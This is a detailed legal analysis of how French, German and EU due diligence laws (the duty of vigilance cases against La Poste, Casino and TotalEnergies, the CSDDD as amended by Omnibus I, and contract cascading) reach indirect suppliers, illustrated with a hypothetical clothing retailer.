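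La Poste was the first company that a French court found to have an inadequate vigilance plan, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *The First French Court Rulings on the Duty of Vigilance* (2024). The publicly owned group has more than 230,000 employees, and its parcel subsidiaries rely heavily on subcontractors. The postal union SUD PTT sued in December 2021, after three formal notices. It pointed to strikes by undocumented workers at depots of the subsidiaries Chronopost and DPD, and to an undeclared worker at another subcontractor who died after an accident in 2012.

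La Poste said that the cases came from fraud by people without work permits or from the negligence of a contractor, whose contract had since ended. It also argued that the law was aimed mainly at countries with weaker labour rules than France. These subcontractors dealt directly with companies in the group, so the case was about how well a company must check suppliers that are clearly covered.

In its *Jugement rendu le 05 Décembre 2023* (2023), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris found La Poste's risk map far too general. One entry for suppliers was just "discrimination" followed by a list of grounds such as age and sex. La Poste had picked 11 business sectors it considered risky from a table of 118 by AFNOR, the French standards body, without explaining what made them risky.

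It had also ranked the risks as they stood after its existing safeguards. Almost everything came out as "minor", "limited" or "under control", so nobody could tell from the map which problems to tackle first. Ordinary corporate risk management often uses this kind of "net" risk, but ranking risks this way assumes that the safeguards work, which is what the plan is meant to check.

The map listed child labour and forced labour but, most strikingly, left out illegal work, which the case file showed was a serious risk.

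La Poste's subcontractor checks were reasonably thorough on paper. Subcontractors filled in an online questionnaire. An AFNOR assessor then reviewed the documents of those with poor scores or in high-risk sectors, and some of these also had an on-site audit. But the questionnaire for firms with fewer than ten employees did not ask about work permits for workers from outside the EU, even though the union said the danger in the transport sector was greatest in small firms. La Poste said it would add the question. Its inspectors were also checking drivers' licences and alcohol levels, although the risk map had no entry for road safety. The court objected to the map rather than to these checks, because without a proper map nobody could judge whether La Poste was checking the right things.

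The court ordered La Poste to draw up a proper risk map, base its subcontractor assessments on that map, work out the alert mechanism with the unions, and publish a real monitoring scheme. It did not add a penalty payment, because La Poste had been improving its plan every year.

The court refused to dictate specific measures. SUD PTT wanted La Poste to terminate contracts immediately when a subcontractor used undeclared labour. The judges noted a press report that some undocumented workers had kept working at the same site after their employer lost its contract. They held that it was up to the company and its stakeholders to decide whether to terminate at once or start with warnings and fines.

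On 17 June 2025 the appeal court upheld all four orders. The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (2025) is also more precise about what a risk map must show. A company need not publish every risk, but it must show the most serious ones, ranked by severity and separately from the measures it has taken. The map can be brief as long as it is specific.

The first judgment had described risk mapping as something done in concert with stakeholders, but the appeal court made clear that the law requires this for the alert mechanism and not for the map. The first court had expected the company to try to build the alert mechanism jointly with the unions, whereas the appeal court described an exchange of information, views and proposals before the company draws it up. La Poste failed this test too, because it had shown the unions slides about a mechanism that already existed and could produce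 no minutes of the meetings.

SUD PTT had also asked for a published list of every subcontractor and supplier with an established relationship. The first court refused. It reasoned that the Constitutional Council had upheld the law partly because the law did not make companies publish information about their commercial strategy, and that the names of suppliers can be trade secrets. It also found that the list might contain thousands of firms and would keep changing, and that the plan could instead group suppliers by sector, location or size.

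The union did not appeal on this point, so the appeal court did not consider it. So under current case law, a claimant cannot demand a public list. The law on confidential disclosure is less clear. SUD PTT had suggested that the list could at least go to staff representatives, who are bound to secrecy. The court took this as evidence that publication was unnecessary, but did not rule on whether representatives could insist on seeing the list.

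In the passage of the 2023 judgment that matters most for suppliers in deeper tiers, the court wrote that a company's risk map must consider risk factors "across the whole value chain", including the location of the activity and the size of the partner firms. The court also expected the alert mechanism to suit the different stages of that chain, whereas La Poste had opened its channel to the staff of tier-one suppliers. This passage favours the broad reading, at least for the first and fourth measures. But the case concerned direct subcontractors, so another court could treat the passage as a side remark, and the appeal court did not repeat it.

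### Casino and the cattle ranches

A case against the supermarket group Casino bears much more directly on tier-two suppliers. Indigenous organisations from the Amazon and French and American environmental groups sued Casino in March 2021 over beef that its Brazilian subsidiary bought from slaughterhouses owned by JBS, the world's largest meat company. JBS bought the cattle from ranches. According to the plaintiffs, three of these slaughterhouses had bought from 592 suppliers that were responsible for clearing at least 50,000 hectares of forest, an area about five times the size of Paris.

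Casino replied that it already had a strict policy for checking the origin of its beef. It also takes the narrow view of the law, and Dubost and Potier name it as a company that explicitly excludes suppliers with which it has no direct relationship. No court appears to have ruled on the merits by late 2026, more than five years after the claim.

The plaintiffs should have little trouble with the first two links. A parent's plan has to cover the companies it controls, and the subsidiary's purchases from JBS look regular enough to be established. Casino could argue that only its subsidiary had a relationship with JBS, but accepting that argument would make the law very easy to escape, and the final wording does not require the parent to be the buyer.

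The ranches are a harder case. On AFEP's reading, they are outside the plan. On Jazottes's reasoning, the plaintiffs could focus on JBS, because buying cattle is one of its activities and buying from ranches that clear forest is a risk in that activity. They would still have to meet the second condition, that the activity is tied to the relationship. JBS has many customers, and the 50,000 hectares are the total for everyone who supplied the three slaughterhouses, so the figure does not show how much of the beef in Casino's Brazilian shops came from cleared land. A court might not need that information, since the law is about risks and a supplier base with that much clearing is plainly a risk. For damages, the plaintiffs would probably need a closer link.

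The newer paragraph on deforestation may not help them much either, because it covers production and transport to France, and a Brazilian supermarket chain sells its beef mainly to Brazilians.

### TotalEnergies and its customers' emissions

The law mentions suppliers and subcontractors but not customers. But on 25 June 2026 the Paris court held that TotalEnergies must address its customers' greenhouse gas emissions in its plan. Four environmental and anti-corruption associations and the City of Paris had brought the case, which began in 2020.

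Companies usually report emissions in three "scopes". Scope 1 comes from their own sites and vehicles, scope 2 from the electricity they buy, and scope 3 from everything else connected with the business, including customers burning the fuel it sells. For 2024, TotalEnergies put scopes 1 and 2 combined at 34 million tonnes of CO2 and scope 3 at 342 million. Its plan mapped only scopes 1 and 2. The company argued that scope 3 emissions came from the activities of customers, whom it does not control and whom the law does not cover.

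The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026) avoided this objection by treating the emissions as a result of the group's *own* activities, because oil that a company extracts, refines and sells will inevitably be burned, wherever and whenever that happens. The court added that TotalEnergies can easily calculate these emissions and can influence them through its investments and the mix of energy it sells. The UK Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about an oil project in *Finch* (2024).

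The court ordered TotalEnergies to add scope 3 emissions to its risk map within six months, together with related measures. As in the La Poste case, it declined to choose the measures. The claimants had asked for production cuts and an end to new oil and gas projects, but the court held that it could not set the company a target. It will review the revised plan when proceedings resume on 21 January 2027, according to its press release, *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026).

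Both sides could welcome parts of the judgment. That day, TotalEnergies (2026) praised the refusal to restrict its production and promised to supplement its plan. It has since appealed, according to the law firm Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), but the order applies in the meantime. NYU Stern's *TotalEnergies* (2026), a comment on the ruling, raises the possibility that the reasoning extends to any company whose customers cause significant emissions by using its products.

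In principle, the reasoning could apply to suppliers too. If harm two tiers away results from the company's own conduct, a claimant would not need an established relationship with the firm where it happens. For example, if the retailer caused the rush by changing a design late, the danger in the workshop results partly from the retailer's own conduct, much like "contributing" to harm under the UN Guiding Principles.

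But the causal link is much weaker than with oil, because practically all fuel gets burned, while most rush orders do not end up in a building with locked exits. A claimant would need evidence that this retailer's ordering practices regularly lead to work being done in unsafe places. The argument also depends on a first-instance judgment that is under appeal.

### The workshop and the spinning mill under French law

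The retailer has to include the garment maker in its plan even if no one has complained. After the La Poste ruling, an entry such as "health and safety at suppliers" would not be enough. The retailer would have to name the specific danger in its risk map, such as fire in multi-storey sewing factories, and show where it ranks. If the retailer buys by tender every season, it could argue that the relationship is not established. No court appears to have decided that point under this law.

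The workshop sewed a single rush order, which is hardly substantial for a retailer of this size, so the job is occasional even on the justice ministry's broader approach. On AFEP's reading, the retailer can leave the workshop out of its vigilance plan. Jazottes's reading would include subcontracting by the garment maker in the plan, and the retailer should have a way of finding out how often it happens. The La Poste case indirectly supports Jazottes's reading, because the courts faulted the company's risk map for omitting a risk that was well known in its line of business, and unauthorised subcontracting is well known in clothing.

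Jazottes's argument, as Dubost and Potier present it, concerns subcontractors whose contract does not forbid them to subcontract further. A retailer whose contract does forbid it should still treat subcontracting as a risk if it knows that suppliers widely ignore such bans.

The spinning mill is harder to bring in because it has no dealings with the retailer and two other firms stand between them. Dubost and Potier would include it, since they want the plan to cover the whole chain. A court that took the 2023 passage on the value chain seriously might include it too, and the map should then at least mention bonded labour in the region's spinning industry. On the narrow reading, the retailer has no duty to the mill's workers under this law, even if it learns about the bonded labour. An NGO report could trigger a German company's duties, but it would not have that effect in France.

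If a union or campaign group thought the retailer's plan ignored the workshop, it would send a formal notice, wait three months and go to the Paris court. Going by the two judgments so far, the court would probably order the retailer to add subcontracting to its risk map and adopt suitable measures of its own choosing. This can take years. SUD PTT sent its first notice in July 2020 and won its case in December 2023, and the appeal ended in June 2025.

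## The EU Directive and its "chain of activities"

The EU Directive covers every business that helps to make a company's products, however many contracts away it is and however short its involvement. How closely the company must look at each of them depends on where severe harm is most likely. The duties start only on 26 July 2029. The EU settled on this rule in February 2026, after four years in which the treatment of indirect suppliers changed with each new text:

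| Text | Indirect suppliers within reach | Where a company must look closely |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, February 2022 | Those in an "established business relationship" | At all of these |
| Directive, June 2024 | All | Where its mapping shows the most likely and most severe harm |
| Omnibus proposal, February 2025 | All | At direct suppliers, and at an indirect one only on "plausible information" |
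| Amended Directive, February 2026 | All | Where its scoping shows the most likely and most severe harm |

### "Established" relationships

The European Commission proposed the Directive on 23 February 2022. According to its notes on the proposal, companies would have had to look for harm in their own operations, at their subsidiaries, and in their established business relationships, direct or indirect.

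The articles reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)71* (2022) treated a business relationship as "established" if, given its intensity or duration, it was lasting or the company could expect it to last, and if it was more than a negligible or ancillary part of the value chain. Companies had to reassess this at least once a year.

This looks like the French test, but the Commission answered a question that French lawyers still argue about. According to one of the proposal's recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law without creating duties of their own), once a direct relationship was established, every indirect relationship linked to it counted as established too. The retailer has bought from its garment maker for eight years, so its relationships with the fabric mill and the spinning mill would also have counted as established.

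It is less clear whether the rules would have covered the workshop. It sewed one rush order, which is hardly a lasting relationship under the article, but under the recital it was linked to a lasting one. A court would probably have given the article more weight. If the retailer had changed garment makers every season, the rules might not have covered any of its chain.

Critics objected to the test for several reasons. ECCJ, a European coalition of campaign groups, questioned in its *Analysis of proposal for a directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2022) whether the duties would extend far enough along the chain. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre objected that under the UN and OECD standards, companies should focus on their most serious risks, however close or distant the business relationship is. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2022), which advises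 the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, warned that the term was unclear even though the reach of the duties and the penalties depended on it.

The member states' governments, which meet in the Council, dropped the test that autumn. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a note dated 28 November, records that they had abandoned "the whole concept". The Commission had tried to keep the work manageable by leaving some suppliers out. The Council included those suppliers too, and instead strengthened the risk-based approach. Companies would map their chains, examine the riskiest parts in depth and deal with the most serious harm first.

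### What the chain includes

The governments also disagreed about whether to cover the whole "value chain", including what happens after a sale, or only the "supply chain". They chose the neutral term "chain of activities", partly because no other EU law had defined it, and excluded the use of the company's products. The 2024 Directive adopted the term, and the 2026 amendments did not change its definition.

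The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is the consolidated text with those amendments. Article 3 defines a direct business partner as one that has a commercial agreement with the company related to the company's operations, products or services. An indirect partner has no such agreement but carries out business operations related to the company's operations, products or services. Neither definition refers to the duration or value of the dealings.

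The upstream part of the chain covers the activities of all business partners related to producing the company's goods or providing its services. These include design, extraction, sourcing, manufacture, transport, storage and supply, as well as the development of the product or service. The definition has no limit by tier, so a clothing company's chain includes both the garment maker and the cotton farm.

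The downstream part is much shorter. It includes only the distribution, transport and storage of the company's product by partners acting for the company or on its behalf. A haulier that the retailer hires to take shirts to its shops is therefore in the chain, but an independent boutique that buys some of the shirts and resells them on its own account presumably is not. The distribution, transport and storage of weapons and other controlled goods also fall outside the chain once a state has authorised their export.

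The recitals also exclude disposal of the product and the downstream partners of companies that sell services from the chain (Council of the European Union, 2024). For banks and insurers, the chain includes only the upstream part. It also excludes customers who burn an oil company's fuel, so the Paris court's reasoning about TotalEnergies has no counterpart in this definition.

### Mapping and in-depth assessment in the 2024 text

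Article 8 governs how a company finds harm in its chain. In the version that the European Union (2025) published before the amendment, it had two steps:

1. Mapping. The company had to map its own operations, those of its subsidiaries and those of its business partners in the chain, to identify the general areas where harm was most likely and most severe.
2. In-depth assessment. It then had to examine those areas closely.

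"Areas" could be countries, products or stages of production. The article did not require a file on every supplier, although companies and their advisers often feared that mapping would require one. If several partners at different levels had the information the company needed, it had to prioritise asking those where harm was most likely, when this was reasonable. A retailer worried about spinning mills would contact the mills, if it knew them, before sending a questionnaire to every garment maker.

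Under Article 9, which still applies, a company that finds more harm than it can tackle at once must start with the most severe and most likely harm. Once it has addressed this within a reasonable time, it must turn to the rest. According to the 2024 recitals, the company should not give a case priority because the supplier is close, because the company has influence over the supplier, or because the company might be liable.

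Those recitals also cover missing information. If a supplier refuses to answer and the company has no legal way to make it answer, nobody should hold the gap against the company. But the company should be able to explain the gap, and should take reasonable steps to close it as soon as possible.

### The "plausible information" proposal

On 26 February 2025, about eight months after the Directive's adoption, the Commission proposed amending it as part of Omnibus I, a package meant to cut the cost of sustainability rules. Under the proposed articles, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)81* (2025), companies would still have had to map the whole chain, but they would have had to assess only their direct business partners in depth. They would have had to assess an indirect partner in depth only if they had "plausible information" suggesting that harm had arisen or might arise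 there.

The Commission explained in a recital that plausible information was objective and allowed the company to conclude with a reasonable degree of likelihood that it was true. A complaint could be enough, as could a credible report by journalists or an NGO, news of a recent incident, or recurring problems at certain locations.

The company would also have had to assess an indirect partner whenever the relationship was indirect only because of an artificial arrangement to avoid the duty. This resembles the German rule on sham transactions. Even without plausible information, the company would have had to seek a contractual promise from direct partners to pass its code of conduct on to their own suppliers.

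The result would have been close to the German Act, which also makes the duty towards an indirect supplier depend on what the company knows, and it would have led to the same dispute about regional information. A map showing that bonded labour is common in a spinning region describes the region, while the proposed article referred to harm in the operations of an indirect partner. The recital's "recurring problems at certain locations" suggests that regional information could be enough, but a company could have argued otherwise.

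The Commission argued mainly that the rules burdened companies, including small suppliers that had to answer questions from large customers. It could point to *The future of European competitiveness*, a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, which described the EU's framework as "a major source of regulatory burden". Business associations such as BusinessEurope, the main federation of European employers, supported limiting the duties to direct partners. There is a practical case for this limit, since a company can usually demand answers only from firms it has contracts with.

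NGOs objected that the limit would draw companies' attention away from where the worst abuses happen and that it broke with the UN Guiding Principles. OECD Watch, a network of NGOs, called the package a deregulatory attempt to scale back key protections.

It is hard to say how much the limit would have harmed workers in deeper tiers. The requirement for plausible information was not very hard to meet. A campaign group could have met it by sending the retailer a good report on the spinning mill, and the duty would then have applied. The limit would have done the most harm where no journalist, union or NGO was working, because nobody there would have produced the information. It could also have worked against its own purpose, because direct suppliers, many of them small, would have faced most of the questions and contract clauses.

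The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, concluded that the Commission's reopening of the law without an impact assessment, public consultation or climate analysis was maladministration, according to Debevoise's *Sustainability Reporting and Due Diligence Requirements After the Omnibus* (2025). The Ombudsman cannot annul a law, so the negotiations continued.

In June 2025, the EU governments agreed on a compromise (Council of the European Union, 2025) that kept due diligence focused on direct partners, except where there was objective and verifiable information about harm further along the chain. The European Parliament preferred to let companies look wherever in the chain the risks were. The Parliament's version prevailed on this point in the deal the two sides reached in December 2025, and the final Article 8 does not contain the words "plausible information".

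### How the final rule works

Omnibus I, which the European Union adopted on 24 February 2026, keeps the two steps of the 2024 text. It makes the first step less demanding and regulates what a company may ask of others in the second.

A company starts with a "scoping exercise" to identify the general areas, across its operations and its whole chain, where harm is most likely and most severe. It must consider facts about its partners, the countries involved (such as how well a state enforces its labour law), the sector, and the products. It relies "solely on reasonably available information". According to the recitals, this will generally rule out asking business partners for information, and the company need not look for harm firm by firm. Companies have some flexibility in judging what information is reasonably available to them.

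The first disputes will probably be about that flexibility. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) describes the scoping as based on information that is "already reasonably available", but the published article does not contain the word "already". The difference could matter because a company might take "already" to mean only what it has on file, whereas the published wording seems to include a public report that anyone can find in an afternoon, even if nobody in the company has read it.

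**In-depth assessment.** The company then examines the areas that the scoping has picked out, wherever they are in the chain. According to the recitals, it should obtain accurate and reliable information on the nature, extent, causes, severity and likelihood of the harm. Three rules govern how it does so:

- It may request information from a business partner only where that information is necessary. If the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company may do so only when it cannot reasonably get the information by other means.
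- If several partners could supply the information, it gives priority, where reasonable, to asking those where the harm is most likely.
- If harm is "equally likely to occur or equally severe" in several areas, it may start with the areas that involve direct partners.

Article 9's rules on prioritising harms then work as before, but they now also bar supervisors from penalising a company merely because it has not yet addressed a less significant harm. Articles 10 and 11 require companies to take appropriate measures against harm that they have identified *or should have identified*. Which measures are appropriate depends partly on who causes the harm, whether this is a direct or an indirect partner, and how much influence the company has.

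The 5,000-employee limit covers nearly every supplier in a chain like the retailer's, but the company may still ask a supplier for information that only the supplier has. "Other means" of getting information include independent reports, digital tools, industry initiatives and the company's own complaints channel, none of which will normally show where a particular factory sent a particular order. The limit also applies only to the in-depth assessment. It does not prevent a company from checking whether a supplier is keeping a promise in its contract, which is a separate duty under Article 10.

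This limit is easy to confuse with one for sustainability reporting, a separate set of rules that the same package amended. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* mentions that companies with fewer than 1,000 employees need not give larger partners more information than the voluntary reporting standards contain. In the legal text, this protection concerns requests made for sustainability reporting. For due diligence requests, the threshold is 5,000 employees and the test is whether the information is necessary.

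Article 5 generally protects trade secrets, but that protection does not cover the identity of direct and indirect business partners when a company needs it for due diligence and can justify the request. A garment maker therefore has a weaker excuse than before for withholding its mills' names from a retailer. However, the rule gives the retailer no way to force a firm in Bangladesh to answer.

Article 8 has "or" between "equally likely" and "equally severe", so a company could argue that it may start with its direct partners whenever harm is equally likely there and deeper in the chain, even if the deeper harm is far worse. That reading fits badly with the rest of the article, which directs companies to the places where harm is both most likely and most severe. Even on that reading, the company would still have to assess the other areas later. But Article 8 sets no deadline for finishing,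 so a company with many risky direct suppliers could take a long time to reach the indirect ones.

*HRW criticises watering down of CSDDD as EU Parliament approves Omnibus agreement* (2025) quotes a Human Rights Watch advocate who called what remained of the Directive "a skeleton", though the organisation also stressed that the due diligence obligations had survived. The second point seems more important for indirect suppliers, because the reach of Article 8 remains largely intact. The Directive lost much of its strength elsewhere, including its EU-wide rule on civil liability and its duty to adopt a climate plan. As a last resort, companies must now only suspend a relationship with a supplier, not end it.

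### Which companies, and from when

The largest cut was in the number of companies covered. The 2024 text applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above 450 million euros. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, counted fewer than 3,400 EU-based corporate groups above those thresholds, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Omnibus I raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros.

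A company must meet both conditions in two consecutive financial years. A parent company that falls short alone is covered if its group meets them. The retailer with staff split between France and Spain, which falls outside the French law, would therefore be covered. Separate, lower turnover thresholds apply to companies that earn large royalties from franchises or licences.

Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass the necessary laws, and must apply them from 26 July 2029. Companies then report on their due diligence for financial years starting in 2030 or later. A directive of April 2025 had already postponed the original dates, and Omnibus I postponed the deadline for national law by another year. Until the new national laws take effect, the retailer's duties come from the German Act or the French law, not from the Directive.

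The Commission has until 26 July 2027 to adopt general guidelines on how to carry out due diligence and guidance on model contract clauses. The guidelines could settle what "reasonably available" means, and companies would then have two years to adapt. But national parliaments will have only one year after the guidelines to meet their own deadline, and any that legislate sooner, as Germany's government says it wants to, will have to do so without the guidelines.

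National parliaments have little room to choose another boundary. The 2024 text already barred them from departing from the core of Article 8. A comparison by the environmental law group ClientEarth shows that the amended Article 4 extends the ban to all of Articles 8 and 9 and to most of the rules on preventing and ending harm. A member state may still adopt stricter rules for specific products or situations. According to the recitals, though, it may not set its own rules for due diligence in general or for an entire sector. Germany could therefore hardly keep "substantiated knowledge" as the general test for companies under the Directive, and France could hardly keep the "established commercial relationship".

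Omnibus I also loosened the clause meant to stop member states from using the Directive to weaken existing protections. The clause now expressly allows them to adjust their national due diligence laws, "in particular their scope", to align them with the Directive. This lowers the legal obstacle to the German plan to cover only the largest companies, but may not remove it, because it is unclear whether cutting a law back counts as aligning it with the Directive.

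The Commission must report by 26 July 2031 on how the Directive is working. The report must consider whether to return to the thresholds of 1,000 employees and 450 million euros in turnover, and whether to cover high-risk sectors separately.

The United States has pressed for changes in how the Directive applies to foreign companies. A non-EU company falls under the Directive if its turnover in the EU exceeds 1.5 billion euros, regardless of how many employees it has, so the rules would apply to the supply chains of large American companies. In a joint statement with the US in August 2025, the EU committed to addressing American concerns about applying the Directive to companies from countries with high-quality rules of their own. Omnibus I raised this threshold from 450 million euros, which takes many foreign companies out of the Directive's scope. However, Article 2 of the amended text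 contains no exemption based on a company's home country, so granting one would require another change in the law.

### Applying the rule to the retailer

The retailer has 6,000 employees and a turnover of 2 billion euros, so the directive will cover it from July 2029 if it stays that size. The workshop and the spinning mill are both in its chain of activities, because the workshop sews its shirts and the mill makes yarn for them. The workshop is included even though it has had only one order.

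In scoping, the retailer would look at general areas such as "sewing in Bangladesh" or "cotton spinning in this region", without needing to know that either business exists. Public reports describe dangerous unregistered workshops, and the retailer's own order records surely count as reasonably available information. If those records show factories accepting more orders than they can sew, the retailer can hardly leave out subcontracting. Locked exits are a severe risk, so sewing would very probably qualify for an in-depth assessment.

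The retailer would then want to know where its orders go. If the garment maker has 2,000 employees, the retailer must first try other sources, such as an industry database or its own inspectors' findings. If these do not reveal the workshop, the retailer may ask the garment maker, which cannot claim that the workshop's name is a trade secret. If the garment maker refuses, the retailer should record why it could not get the name and keep trying.

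Once the retailer learns about the locked exits, it has to act. The measures in Article 10 include changing its own purchasing practices, so a retailer whose late design changes cause the rush orders would have to look at those changes. As a last resort, it must stop placing new orders with the partner "in the chain of activities of which" the harm has arisen, and suspend existing business where its contract allows. That partner can be the garment maker, even though the locked doors are at the workshop. Before suspending, the retailer must consider whether doing so would cause manifestly worse harm, for example if the garment maker's workers lost their jobs.

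Under the EU rule, the retailer would look into spinning because of the risk in the region, even if no report names a mill. If reliable reports describe bonded labour in the region's mills, the retailer's scoping should identify spinning as an area of likely and severe harm. Under the 2025 proposal, the retailer could have argued that such reports did not concern any of its own partners. Now it would have to trace the yarn by asking the spinning mill, if it knows which one it is, or otherwise the fabric mill or the garment maker.

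The retailer might prefer to begin with the garment maker's own factories. If it found that only excessive overtime was likely there, that harm would be less severe than bonded labour at the mills, and on the better reading of Article 8 the retailer could not put the factories first. If the factories had a serious fire risk, the harms might well be equally severe, and the retailer could start with the factories and turn to the mills afterwards.

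If no one has written about bonded labour in the region, the scoping may miss it. Under the recitals, a company that took appropriate measures need not find every harm and should face no penalty for the ones it missed. If the retailer scoped carelessly and overlooked well-known reports, it would be in breach, because it should have identified the mill's bonded labour. The maximum fine must be 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which for the retailer is 60 million euros. Unlike the German Act, Article 27 does not set a lower ceiling for harm at indirect suppliers.

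## Passing the duty down by contract

The retailer has a contract only with the garment maker. To extend its rules to the two mills, it usually relies on contractual cascading, in which the garment maker promises to follow the retailer's code of conduct and to obtain the same two promises from its own suppliers. The fabric mill then makes these promises to the garment maker, the spinning mill makes them to the fabric mill, and so on down to the cotton farm.

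Each contract binds only the two firms that sign it. If the spinning mill breaks its promise, the fabric mill can enforce it, but the retailer can only complain that the garment maker failed to pass the clause on or insist on it. The garment maker can't sign on behalf of the mills, because contracts at the expense of third parties are generally invalid, as BAFA notes in its guidance paper *Collaboration in the supply chain between obliged enterprises and their suppliers*.

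### What the laws ask for

Under section 6(4) of the German Act, a company that finds a risk at a direct supplier should get the supplier's contractual promise to meet its expectations and to "appropriately address" them along the supply chain. This wording is loose enough that the garment maker could copy the clause into its own contracts, train its mills or choose them more carefully. The contract must also provide for checks, which the company must carry out according to the risk. According to BAFA's guidance, regular written declarations from the supplier that all is well are not generally sufficient checks.

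The EU Directive, which companies must follow from July 2029, describes the cascade more explicitly. Under Article 10, a company must, where relevant, "seek" a direct partner's assurance that the partner will comply with the company's code of conduct, including by obtaining corresponding assurances from its own partners. Because the duty is to seek the assurance, a partner's refusal does not by itself put the company in breach. Article 11 has the same rule for harm that has already happened.

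If other measures fail, the company may also seek an assurance directly from an indirect partner. The retailer could then sign an agreement with the spinning mill, even though it buys nothing from the mill. The mill would presumably want something in return, such as money for repairs.

EU law also requires companies to take appropriate measures to verify every such promise, and they may use an independent verifier. If the supplier is a small or medium-sized firm, the contract terms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and the company must pay for any independent verification. If such a supplier asks to pay part of the cost, it may show the results to its other customers, which could spare it another audit.

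The French law does not mention contract clauses.

### The buyer keeps its own duties

Some German companies have used these clauses to make their suppliers do all the due diligence. BAFA's guidance includes an example of a code of conduct that BAFA considers unacceptable. In it, a supplier too small to be covered by the Act promises to respect a long list of prohibitions, analyse and rank the risks in its own supply chains, prevent and remedy violations, and set up a complaints procedure. The buyer promises nothing and reserves the right to order specific measures.

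BAFA objects that the Act places these duties on the large company, which cannot transfer them. The buyer has to do its own risk analysis and then ask each supplier for promises that fit the risks it found. It should also show the supplier how to keep those promises and say whether the buyer will help. If a supplier refuses an unreasonable clause, such as one that costs far more to comply with than the purchase price covers, the refusal does not excuse the buyer. According to the law firm Linklaters' *German Supply Chain Due Diligence Act*, BAFA also urges suppliers to be cautious about signing such codes.

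A company that relies on blanket promises risks an inspection, but BAFA's current instructions make a fine for a badly drafted code alone unlikely.

Likewise, under the recitals of the EU Directive, the Commission's guidance on model clauses must reflect the principle that contractual assurances alone cannot satisfy the due diligence standards, and the clauses should not transfer the company's obligations to its partners.

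Questionnaires cause a similar problem. In another of BAFA's examples, a company sends the same questionnaire and standard assurance to all its suppliers, including an IT provider, a law firm and a craft business in Germany, and threatens those that do not reply. BAFA says this does not meet the Act's requirements. It adds that many suppliers receive large numbers of questionnaires asking for essentially the same information in different formats, and that buyers often can't use the answers in their risk analysis. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents many of the companies that send such questionnaires, also complained of duplicate questionnaires and excessive data demands on small firms in its answers to the Commission's *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive Guidelines* (2026). Both describe the burden, but neither gives a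 figure for the hours or costs involved, and nobody seems to have measured it properly.

Shorter, more specific questionnaires would help. The shipping company Hapag-Lloyd asks its trucking suppliers whether they deduct money from wages for late deliveries, and asks its feeder shipping suppliers whether their routes are exposed to piracy. The EU Directive's limits on information requests will push other companies toward questionnaires like these.

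### One-sided and shared clauses

The main alternative to BAFA's bad example is the European Model Clauses, which an independent group of lawyers and academics has been working on since 2022 without a request from the Commission. The group published a first draft for consultation in July 2024 and expected to publish version 1.0 in the last quarter of 2026, according to the Responsible Contracting Project's *The European Model Clauses (EMCs)*. The project, based at Rutgers Law School in the United States, coordinates the consultations.

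The Commission is still preparing its own guidance on model clauses. It held a public consultation in summer 2026 and plans to adopt a set of guidelines in the first quarter of 2027, according to the law firm Covington's *European Commission Seeks Public Input on CSDDD Guidelines* (2026). Companies may not get ready-made clauses. The Commission's questionnaire refers to a duty to issue model clauses, but BusinessEurope's *A reduction program with a clear target* (2026) argues that the Directive provides only for guidance about them. The wording of Article 18, "guidance about voluntary model contractual clauses", supports BusinessEurope's reading.

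The two kinds of clause differ roughly as follows:

| | One-sided clause | Shared-responsibility clause |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's promise | Perfect compliance, so any violation is a breach | To work with the buyer to find, prevent and remedy harm |
| Price | The buyer makes no commitment | The buyer commits to responsible purchasing, including on price and order changes |
| Support | The supplier bears the cost of complying | The buyer helps, for example with training or cheap loans for safety upgrades |
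| Leaving the contract | The buyer may end it at the first sign of trouble | The supplier gets a chance to put things right, and the buyer leaves only as a last resort |

*Moving Toward Shared Responsibility* (Dadush and Schönfelder, 2026) makes the case for shared clauses. It describes buyers whose code of conduct demands a living wage while their purchasing staff choose suppliers for low cost and speed. The contract then puts all the blame on the supplier, even when the buyer's price caused the breach.

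The Directive already requires some of what the shared clauses contain. A company must, where relevant, change its purchasing practices and support small partners. If following the code would threaten a small partner's survival, this support includes financial help, such as loans or guaranteed orders. Writing these duties into the contract would let the supplier hold the buyer to them.

As a last resort, the Directive requires a company to suspend a business relationship, but only where the law governing the relationship allows it. Member states must provide for a right to suspend in contracts under their own law. A retailer whose contract is under the law of Bangladesh may therefore need a clause that gives it this right. Dadush and Schönfelder argue that a company may still terminate a contract, but must then take at least as much care as with a suspension. This is a sensible inference,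 though the Directive sets conditions only for suspension. In Germany, BAFA warns that a clause threatening termination could be void under the law on standard contract terms.

Their most important claim is that one-sided clauses make suppliers hide problems, because a supplier that admits a problem may lose the contract. They base this on discussions with dozens of companies over the years, and they lead the project that promotes the alternative. Still, the workshop example fits their account. If the retailer's contract forbids subcontracting and allows immediate termination, a garment maker that has fallen behind has good reason to use the workshop and not tell the retailer.

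BusinessEurope rejects the European Model Clauses as going far beyond the Directive, and does not want the Commission to base its guidance on them. Yet it accepts much of their content, including commitments by both sides, a proportionate split of audit and remediation costs, and no automatic right to terminate when harm occurs. It seems most worried that courts and regulators would treat any clause the Commission recommends as the minimum standard.

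### How far a promise travels

Suppose that at each link, 80 percent of the time, the buyer passes the clause on and the supplier means to keep it. The clause then reaches the garment maker 80 percent of the time, the fabric mill 64 percent, the spinning mill 51 percent and the cotton farm, the fourth link, about 41 percent (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). For the clause to reach the farm 80 percent of the time, each link would have to succeed about 95 percent of the time.

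The 80 percent is an assumption, since there seems to be no study of how far suppliers pass a clause down a chain. The calculation also makes several simplifications, some of which make the result too high and others too low.

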